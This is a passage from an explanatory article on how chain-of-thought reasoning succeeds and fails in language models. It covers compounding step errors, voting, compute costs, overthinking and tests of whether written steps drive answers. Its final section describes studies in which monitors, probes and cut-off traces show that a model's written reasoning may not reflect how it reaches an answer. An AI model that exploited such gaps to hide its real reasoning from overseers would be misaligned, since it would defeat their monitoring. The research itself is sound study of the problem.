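An agent that acts on the world may also be unable to undo its actions. *SecondChance* (2026) tested twelve models at 57 points where an error had happened and a fix existed. In two of the test environments, the best model completed 54% of the repairs when it had a plan, and nine of the twelve models corrected nothing without one. Reasoning training doesn't always help an agent notice faults, either. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), reasoning models detected faults 9 percentage points less often than matched models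 without reasoning, and recovered no better.

### Errors that grow or fade

So far a step has been either right or wrong. When steps contain approximate numbers, an error has a size, and later steps can enlarge or shrink it. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) bounds this growth using the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much a later output changes when an earlier one changes slightly. The norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a small error.

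If each step depends only on the one before, an error at step t reaches the final step T multiplied by at most

‖Jₜ₊₁‖ × ‖Jₜ₊₂‖ × … × ‖J_T‖.

With a norm of 1.1 at every step, an error grows up to 117-fold over 50 steps. With a norm of 0.9, it shrinks to at most about half a percent of its original size. The full bound sums the products of these norms over every path from an early error to the end, because a transformer's later steps can read all the earlier ones.

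Some procedures correct themselves in this way. Li, Duan and colleagues proved that simple one-layer transformers, trained to write out the steps of gradient descent on regression problems, learn weights whose norms are below one. Each step moves toward the solution from wherever the last one ended, so a longer trace gives a more accurate answer. In running parity, by contrast, a wrong value stays wrong until a second mistake flips it back.

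On graph problems with up to six steps, the bound rose along with the measured error, but it was about 8 times too large for a Qwen model and between 100,000 and a million times too large for Llama and Gemma models. It is better suited to comparing training methods than to predicting failure. Training that kept the norms low raised accuracy by an average of 3.5% over seven tasks.

### Error rates that vary along the chain

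Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on puzzles where the solver must reach a given order of up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. They argue that the error rate rises with each step, because attention to the current state weakens as the trace grows. For GPT-4o they fitted a rate of 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for every step taken. The chance that m steps are all right is then at most

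exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)),

which drops to one half at 22 steps. A constant 2% would allow about 35. The fitted curve gives 77% at 10 steps and 34% at 30, and GPT-4o scored 78% and 34%. Across the twelve models, which also included o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell below one half at between 19 and 31 steps.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guo, Wu and Yiu fitted the parameters to these same scores and did not measure the error rate at each step directly. Puzzles that need more swaps may also be harder at every step. They did find that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. This doesn't change the chance of a flawless trace, since the first error has already ruled that out, but it does make spontaneous recovery less likely.

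Some steps are much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models two puzzles along with the optimal strategy for each. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few. The difficult moves varied between models.

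For a given average error rate, the chance of getting every step right is highest when all steps have the same error rate. For example, a puzzle with 12 pieces of each colour takes 168 moves. Suppose a model always gets 166 of them right and gets each of the other two right half the time. The average error rate is 0.6%, for which the formula gives a 37% chance of success, but the true chance is 25%.

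### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), an Apple study, tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles of adjustable size. Models without a reasoning trace did as well or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and all models failed on larger ones, a result the study called "complete accuracy collapse". In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

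Lawsen replied within days, in a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen objected that the study had counted unsolvable versions of River Crossing as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left together, which is impossible for six or more pairs with a boat for three. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, and cited one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

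The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. The objection about output length explains less. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution would fit within Claude's limit of 64,000 tokens, but the failures began well below 12 disks. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first illegal move came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

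Compounding errors can explain the Hanoi results without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. A constant error rate of 0.67% per move would give that score, and would give 43% for seven disks, 3% for nine and 0.1% for ten. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success, which looks like a collapse on a graph. *A model of errors in transformers* tested this on a ten-disk puzzle with randomly relabelled disks, to rule out memorised solutions, and accuracy again followed the curve for accumulated random errors. Mistakes in carrying out the moves would also explain why the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

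Shojaee and colleagues counter that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed under greedy decoding, which removes chance from token selection. It even collapsed slightly earlier. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but errors could still compound because the most probable token can also be wrong.

Compounding errors do not explain the failures on River Crossing well. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, yet the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested mostly failed it. Finding a legal move takes search, while in the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives the next move. Not all reasoning models of the time had this weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the smallest puzzles and solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's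 difficulty.

### Voting on whole answers

Because the chance of success is roughly exp(−en), a remedy has to lower either the error rate e or the number of steps n. Self-consistency, the simplest form of voting, does neither. It samples many traces for the same problem and takes the most common final answer, which helps when the right answer keeps recurring and the wrong ones differ from one another. But for a chain of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate, only about one trace in 23,000 is right, so the sample will usually contain no correct answer to choose.

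Plain voting also fails on problems where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off the last quarter of each trace, have the model rewrite it, and weight the trace's vote by whether the answer stays the same. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reproduced its right answers 66% of the time and its wrong ones 22%. If a problem had only two possible answers, a weighted vote with those rates would succeed whenever more than 25% of traces were right, while a plain vote would need more than 50%. In their tests, the method matched plain voting's best accuracy with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

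### Voting on each step

Voting on each step lowers the error rate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sample each step repeatedly until one candidate is k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each sample is right with probability p and all the wrong samples agree, which is the worst case. Swapping right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right step k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong step k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This holds for every such pair, so the odds that the vote picks the right step are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to one.

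With a 1% error rate, the odds that a single sample is correct are 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises them to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, so the error rate per step falls to about one in a million. For a chain of n steps, with an error rate of e per sample and a lead of k votes, the chance of getting through the whole chain rises from roughly exp(−en) to exp(−eᵏn).

| Lead required | Error rate after voting | 1,000 steps all right | 1,048,575 steps all right |
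|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 90.3% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

A lead of three takes only about three samples per step, and the required lead grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

The last column gives the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which Meyerson and colleagues' system did without error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning trace, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. Each call saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, which suggests that the formula's constant error rate is a good approximation when every step starts from a short, fresh context.

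Errors must also be independent across votes, since more samples do not help if the model makes the same mistake every time. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since the error rate rose to around 10% in responses longer than about 700 tokens. This removed many of the cases where the first two votes were both wrong.

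Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the run measures how reliably a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can find one or split an open-ended problem into steps small enough to vote on.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If each sample is right 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right step only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of five lowers that to 12%. Checkers Jumping has moves like this. Pushkin and Abbé tested the model on this puzzle with one call per move, with voting added, and with their own method, which lets the model look ahead. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

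| Model | Pieces of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved nearly all the 16-piece puzzles but none of the 15-piece ones, so a few bad moves matter more than the length of the chain.

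In the lookahead method, the system first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they disagree, the model writes out runs of eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before, and the system takes a vote on the next move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then correct the move within the same response. Cutting the context to a single step stops old errors from spreading but also removes the evidence that would expose a new one. The lookahead method would still accept a wrong move if every sample agreed on it.

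### Checking steps and using tools

A separate check on each step can lower the error rate without a vote. If the checker catches 90% of wrong steps and the model then tries again, a 1% error rate per step falls to about 0.1%. A second checker that misses different errors would bring it to about 0.01%, low enough for a chain of 1,000 steps to succeed about 90% of the time.

Models have become better at finding errors in a chain of thought. Von Recum and colleagues asked several models to find the first wrong step in a faulty chain. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44% of the time and o3 91%. On sorting words, the figures were 35% and 64%, so a checker that is reliable on one kind of step may miss a third of the errors on another.

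A tool, such as a program the model writes or calls, shortens the chain the model has to get right. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, Claude Opus 4, o3 and other models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, and standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

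Guo, Wu and Yiu compared written reasoning with the use of an exact search program on their swapping puzzles. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the models solved between 17% and 42% by written reasoning. Telling them the length of the shortest solution added about six percentage points. With the program, they solved between 76% and 94%. The remaining failures came from badly formatted requests and results that the models copied wrongly.

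## What long traces cost, and when more steps stop helping

Voting, checking and backtracking make long chains more reliable, but they all add tokens, and each token takes more computation to generate than the one before.

### The cost of each extra token

To write a token, each attention head compares one query with the stored key of every earlier token. Call each comparison a look-up. After a prompt of n tokens, the first pass makes about n look-ups, the next makes n + 1, and the pass that writes the last token of a trace of length T makes about n + T. The total is about

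nT + T²/2.

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, generating a trace of 1,000 tokens takes 1.5 million look-ups in each head of each layer, 1 million into the prompt and 0.5 million into the trace itself. A trace of 10,000 tokens takes 10 million + 50 million = 60 million, so ten times as many tokens need 40 times as many look-ups. Without a KV cache, even the shorter trace would take more than a billion.

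Besides the look-ups, each pass multiplies the new token's vector by each layer's weight matrices, which takes the same amount of work however long the text is. In a standard layer with vectors of d numbers, the matrices take about 12d² multiplications per token, and looking up each earlier token takes about 2d. The look-ups therefore take more arithmetic than the matrices once the text is longer than 6d tokens, or 24,000 tokens if d is 4,000. With that d, going from a trace of 1,000 tokens to one of 10,000 multiplies the total arithmetic by about 12. For a trace of 100,000 tokens, look-ups make up about two-thirds of the total.

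Tomlinson and colleagues point out that their minimum trace lengths imply a minimum amount of computation. If a problem needs a trace that grows in proportion to the input, the number of look-ups grows at least with the square of the input length. With one trace token for each of n input items, there are about 1.5n² look-ups.

The cache also has to stay in memory until the trace ends, and a server needs a separate cache for each user it is answering. DeepSeek's current model uses 890 bytes per token, so 11,000 tokens take about 10 megabytes. With the cache size per token of the company's first model, they would take 4.3 gigabytes.

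### Delay, effort settings and price

The forward passes run one after another, so generation time is proportional to the trace's length. At 100 tokens per second, a 10,000-token trace takes 100 seconds.

Developers offer effort settings that let users trade time and money for accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026 and since replaced, came in three sizes with five or six settings each. According to Raschka, its "Ultra" setting used about as much effort as "Max" but split the work among four subagents, copies of the model that run at the same time. This saves time only on parts of a task that do not depend on one another.

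Users pay by the token, so a trace ten times as long costs them ten times as much, although the number of attention look-ups grows faster than the trace's length. How much the extra tokens help depends on the difficulty of the problem. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones that write a single short solution. The last column of the table gives the number of extra tokens DeepSeek-R1 used per extra problem it solved.

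| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math 72B: tokens, % correct | DeepSeek-R1: tokens, % correct | Extra tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (primary school) | 213, 96.3 | 845, 97.1 | 79,000 |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 317, 95.8 | 1,056, 96.4 | 123,000 |
| MATH500 (competitions) | 593, 86.8 | 2,704, 96.4 | 22,000 |

The two models differ in more than answer length, so the last column is only a rough guide. But the easy sets left almost no room for improvement.

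### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Researchers say a model is overthinking when it spends many tokens on a problem that needs few. The reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models to add 2 and 3. QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer after 39 tokens and then wrote 862 more. It offered 13 solutions in all, including one that counted objects, one that checked the sum by subtraction, and others that converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

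When the reasoning models solved a problem from the three test sets, their first solution was already right more than 92% of the time and generally took less than 60% of the tokens. They also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. On MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), human annotators judged 73% of the reasoning in long traces useful.

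Later solutions are sometimes useful. In a few percent of the solved problems, the first solution was wrong and a later one was correct, and a model can't know in advance which problems those are. But the models did most of their rechecking where it was least likely to matter.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Extra steps can lower accuracy as well as waste tokens. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the loss of accuracy with a simple model in which longer traces have more steps but each step is easier.

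Suppose a problem takes K operations and the model divides them equally among N steps. In each step it can go wrong in two ways. It may pick out the wrong piece of the problem to work on, with probability K/C, which depends on the size of the whole problem. Or it may pick the right piece and miscalculate, with probability K/(NM), which falls as the steps get smaller. M is the number of operations at which a single step is sure to fail, so a stronger model has a larger M. C is the problem size at which picking the right piece becomes impossible. Leaving out a constant factor, the accuracy is

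A(N) = [(1 − K/C) × (1 − K/(NM))]ᴺ.

Take K = 60, M = 120 and C = 6,000.

| Steps | Operations per step | Wrong piece, per step | Miscalculation, per step | All steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1% | 50% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 15 | 1% | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 6 | 1% | 5% | 54.1% |
| 60 | 1 | 1% | 0.8% | 33.1% |

Wu and colleagues derive the best number of steps exactly:

N* = (K/M) × Z/(Z + 1), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − K/C)/e),

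where W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, the solution w of weʷ = x. Here it gives 3.9. When both error rates are small, N* is close to √(KC/2)/M. A problem four times as large then needs about twice as many steps, and a model with twice the M needs half as many.

The assumption that miscalculation falls in proportion to step size is probably too pessimistic. If halving a step only halves its error rate, the expected number of miscalculations stays at K/M = 0.5 however many steps the model takes, and accuracy cannot exceed e^(−0.5), or 61%. Small steps help real models far more than that on tasks such as running parity. Wu and colleagues show that accuracy still rises and then falls with the number of steps under more general error functions. But the formula has no separate term for a model that notices a mistake and goes back, which reasoning models often do.

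Their experiments, which trained small transformers on sums and varied the number of additions per step, fit the general pattern. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Copying may cause part of this drop. In the format the paper illustrates, each step writes out the rest of the sum again, so 24 steps copy about 300 numbers and 5 steps about 50.

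Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions of varied length from language models for each of 30 hard competition problems. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for one with 72 billion. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports similar peaks across ten reasoning tasks and many models, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports them for several AIME problems. In *Thoughtology*'s multiplication test, however, DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above twelve, whatever the length of its trace. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) found no clear best length for the hardest AIME problems, although very long reasoning could still lower accuracy.

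Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute errors more to a step's position than to its difficulty, since in their account the error rate rises as the trace grows. They argue that if the problem were only that models choose poor lengths, correcting the length should help substantially. On their swapping puzzles, training on traces of the optimal length raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised it by 0.8. They decided for themselves how large a gain would count against their account, but both gains are small. The explanations based on position and difficulty are compatible, and both predict that accuracy peaks at some trace length.

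### Simple questions that longer reasoning gets wrong

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one, the model has to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains a few irrelevant statements about probability.

The experiments varied trace length either by requesting a particular reasoning budget or by letting the model choose, sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. As traces grew longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both set-ups. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 70% to 30% when it chose its own length and the prompt contained five distractors, but not when it was given a budget. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, though it also wrote shorter traces.

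In many of the failed traces, the model considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details. It tended to try to use everything in the prompt, which helps on most problems. On a version of the task worded like famous paradoxes, o3 did better with more distractors. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text hid the resemblance, so o3 no longer treated a trivial question as a hard one.

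Longer reasoning also made some models worse at predicting grades from several features, because they moved from a sensible guess to relying on a plausible but irrelevant feature. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, so the drop in accuracy depends on a particular kind of misleading problem.

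### Do long traces cause wrong answers?

Models write longer traces on hard problems and also get more of them wrong, so a plot across many problems will show long traces failing more often even if length does no harm.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, dealt with this by sampling 16 traces for every question from ten reasoning models and comparing traces only with others for the same question. Longer traces were still less accurate for most models, especially on harder mathematics, though the pattern was mixed on easier questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also compared traces for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest trace was more accurate than a random one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all benchmarks, the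 longest was less accurate than a random one by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

Comparing traces for the same question doesn't show that length causes errors, because an early mistake may cause both the wrong answer and a longer trace as the model tries to recover. Results on Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles suggest that this happens. When models chose their own trace length, most were less often right in their longer traces for a given puzzle, yet Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini scored higher when the prompt gave them a larger reasoning budget.

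Feng, Kempe and colleagues therefore looked for a more specific predictor of wrong answers than length. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph and mark the approaches that the trace had abandoned. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted wrong answers better than length did for all ten models. They then took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS 120B, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue it eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

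| Model | Branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | first failed | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last failed | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | first failed | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | last failed | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

This is much better evidence of cause, because only the text changed. It also fits the finding that outdated values left in the context can mislead a model, since failed branches stay in the context too. The size of the effect may be different for abandoned branches in other traces, because every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer.

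Some long traces consist of many short attempts at a problem. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that reasoning models often dropped a promising approach too early on hard mathematics problems, and switched approaches more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. Such a trace needs fewer approaches and more steps on one of them.

The link between length and failure also doesn't hold everywhere. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that it varied by model on hard programming tasks, and for one model the number of steps correlated strongly with success (a rank correlation of 0.79). The GPT-6 and Claude models that improved with every increase in effort on business data tasks also show that current models can benefit from longer traces.

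### Tasks with no chain to follow

Written steps help most when each step needs the result of an earlier one, and many questions don't have that structure. The first large body of evidence for this came from models of 2023 and 2024. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between direct answers and chains of thought from 110 papers. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

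The team then ran its own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same split. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. A question about where to hold a cup to catch water from a river mostly needs a fact or a judgment, so a later pass has no earlier result to build on. Steps also brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts in a row, possibly because a few dependent look-ups fit into one pass.

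Written steps can also lower accuracy. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In one, the model is given 15 letter strings that follow a hidden grammar and has to classify whether a new string follows it too. GPT-4o scored 87.5% with direct answers and 64.4% with written steps. Guessing would score 50%. On a smaller sample, o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7% and GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%, although these are different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally badly with and without written steps.

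Written steps also make models worse at recognising faces and at learning labels that break a general rule. Results on the other three tasks were mixed, partly because models don't share the limits that cause people trouble. For example, people lose track when they weigh many features of several options, whereas a model can keep them all in its context. A plausible reason for the failures is that written steps carry less information than a forward pass can use. A forward pass can weigh many faint cues at once, but a sentence about the strings has to name a rule, and the answer then follows that rule even if it is wrong.

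More recent tests find the same kinds of exceptions in models trained to reason. *SyntaxBench* (2026) ran the same models with reasoning on and off on character-level tasks. Qwen3.6-27B did better overall with reasoning off when the prompt included one worked example, and reasoning hurt it on palindrome checks, which compare pairs of letters that don't depend on one another. Gemma4-31B scored practically the same in both modes on four tasks it already did almost perfectly. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, extended reasoning helped when the literal reading of a remark was misleading, but it hurt on trick questions about wording and on simple physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about what other people believe peaked at a moderate reasoning length, and that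 capping reasoning tokens prevented some of the failures.

Switching reasoning off altogether would be a poor response. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models without a reasoning phase scored between 80.7% and 97.4% on simple questions but only between 3.5% and 32.1% on questions that call for long reasoning. Switching it off only for simple questions is difficult because the two kinds have to be told apart before answering.

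### Shortening the trace

Shortening a trace cuts look-ups by a larger percentage than it cuts tokens, because of the T² term. Reducing a trace from 10,000 tokens to 5,000 after a 1,000-token prompt removes 71% of the look-ups.

The easiest way to shorten a trace is to ask the model to be brief. The wording of the request made little difference with the stronger models Lee and colleagues tested, but with weaker models, more of the prompts gave lower accuracy than trace length would predict.

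Training can shorten a model's answers without making it less accurate. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, kept the correct ones, and trained the model to prefer short answers to long ones. The longest correct answers averaged 2,259 tokens and the shortest 1,051. Cutting answers after the first correct solution reduced the average to 681 tokens, or 879 if some rechecking was kept. Training the model to drop surplus solutions but keep a little rechecking cut its token use on MATH500 by 48.6% with no loss of accuracy.

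Reinforcement learning can shorten traces without a reward for brevity. In Wu and colleagues' sums with 24 additions, a model that had learned from traces of mixed lengths settled on the 5-step format because that format was right most often. Since training favours accuracy, a model with hard problems to solve may instead settle on longer traces. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the length a Qwen model settled on grew steadily with the difficulty of its training problems, and that larger models settled on shorter traces.

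The length of the traces in the training data also affects performance. Wu and colleagues trained a six-layer model only on traces of the best length, and it beat a nine-layer model trained on mixed lengths. *ReEfBench* (2026) reports that mixing long and short traces can make training stall or collapse. It also found that small models trained on a larger model's traces copied the traces' length but not their reasoning.

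Another approach is to sample several traces and favour the more promising ones. Wu and colleagues group the answers by length and count votes only from the three groups whose answers agree most. This method beat a plain vote on 100 doctoral-level science questions. Feng, Kempe and colleagues sampled 64 traces and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice. Both methods generate many traces to get one answer. Running the traces in parallel and stopping them all when the first one finishes would give an answer sooner, but would still generate several times as many tokens as a single trace.

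A system can also shorten what the model reads without changing how many tokens it writes. If it keeps at most 8,000 tokens in view, a trace of 100,000 tokens takes no more than 800 million look-ups, against 5.1 billion with everything in view. Halo, the system in *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), decides when to do this by tracking how widely the model's attention spreads. Once the accumulated spread passes a threshold, the model summarizes its reasoning and continues from the question and the summary alone. On long-context tasks, Halo succeeded 76.4% of the time, three times as often as a method that adapts the length of its reasoning, and it used a third as many tokens as a tree search. However, attention spread may be a weak signal of errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu estimate that it accounts for only about 11% of the rise in error rate along a trace.

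## Whether the content of the steps does the work

If a trace works as memory, it should stop helping when its content is destroyed. Researchers test this by altering a trace the model has already written and then asking for the answer. They cut the trace short, reword it, or replace it with contentless filler tokens such as dots.

| Alteration | What the model still has | What a drop in accuracy suggests |
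|---|---|---|
| cutting the trace short | the early steps | the later steps still had work to do |
| rewording it | the same steps in other words | the phrasing carried something beyond its plain meaning |
| replacing it with filler | extra positions to compute at | the model needs the content, and extra computation is not enough |

An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the alteration may have left the useful part of the trace intact, or the model may never have needed the trace.

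### The first tests, on four-sentence traces

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran all three tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences. The team cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. The last column of the table gives roughly the average share of shortened traces that led to a different answer from the full trace.

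| Questions | Direct answer, % correct | With steps, % correct | Answers changed by cutting, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 68 | 71 | 12 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 |

Written steps mattered most in algebra, where they changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. The model could answer nearly all the easy science questions without them. On LogiQA, the model relied on its steps, since cutting the trace often changed the answer. But the full trace hardly improved accuracy, because the steps led the model away from a right answer almost as often as toward one.

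In the rewording test, another model paraphrased the opening sentences of a model's reasoning without seeing the question, and the first model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks, so these traces did not depend on information hidden in their phrasing. Rewording did hurt the performance of the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested, probably because it removed phrases such as "wait".

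For this model, extra positions without content did not help. Replacing the trace with dots brought no gain on any task, even when the string of dots was as long as the longest trace, and it slightly lowered accuracy on some.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning, meaning that the written steps less accurately reflect how the model reaches its answer. In their addition test, models gave the same sum with and without steps more often when they were larger or had fewer numbers to add. This suggests that larger models' answers depend less on the steps because these models can do more sums without them.

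### Cutting and probing the traces of reasoning models

Reasoning models write traces hundreds of times longer, which leaves more room for an answer to be settled early. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used three methods to follow two such models through their traces. Forced answering cuts the trace and makes the model answer at once. A probe, which is a small classifier, tries to predict the final answer from the model's internal vectors. A monitor checks whether the text so far indicates an answer.

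On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On harder questions, the probes and the monitor improved together as the steps went on, as one would expect if the steps were producing the answer.

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can make it look less settled on an answer than it is, because the interruption is unusual. Iwase and colleagues avoided this by letting their models continue reasoning from the cut. When its correct traces were cut with a quarter left, GPT-OSS-120B reached the right answer again 95.5% of the time on AIME problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes missed, and 66% of the time on such problems in the olympiad-level science set. About a third of the right answers on the science set were therefore still unsettled at that point.

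In some traces the decision appears only at the end. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would act or abstain. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored no higher than 0.68 until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. The final score may be inflated, since a probe at the end can pick up a decision the model has just written down.

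Probes have a related weakness in the middle of a trace. Just before a model writes "B", its internal vector has to contain whatever produces "B", whether or not B is its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe predicted the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. In two model families, probes placed before an earlier mention of a candidate answer recovered that candidate far better than the eventual answer. The reverse held for another model and task. Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, and as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out, the model may not use it.

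*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) altered finished traces more drastically, by shuffling their tokens, words or lines and by blanking out digits or the answer itself. It reports that reasoning models can extract answers from sparse and reordered traces. This finding concerns only the reading of a finished trace, which already contains the results. Words in the trace usually identify these results, so attention can find them wherever they are. The model still had to produce them in order. Shuffling a bare list of running parities would hide which value is last, because only its position shows this.

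### What a filler token adds

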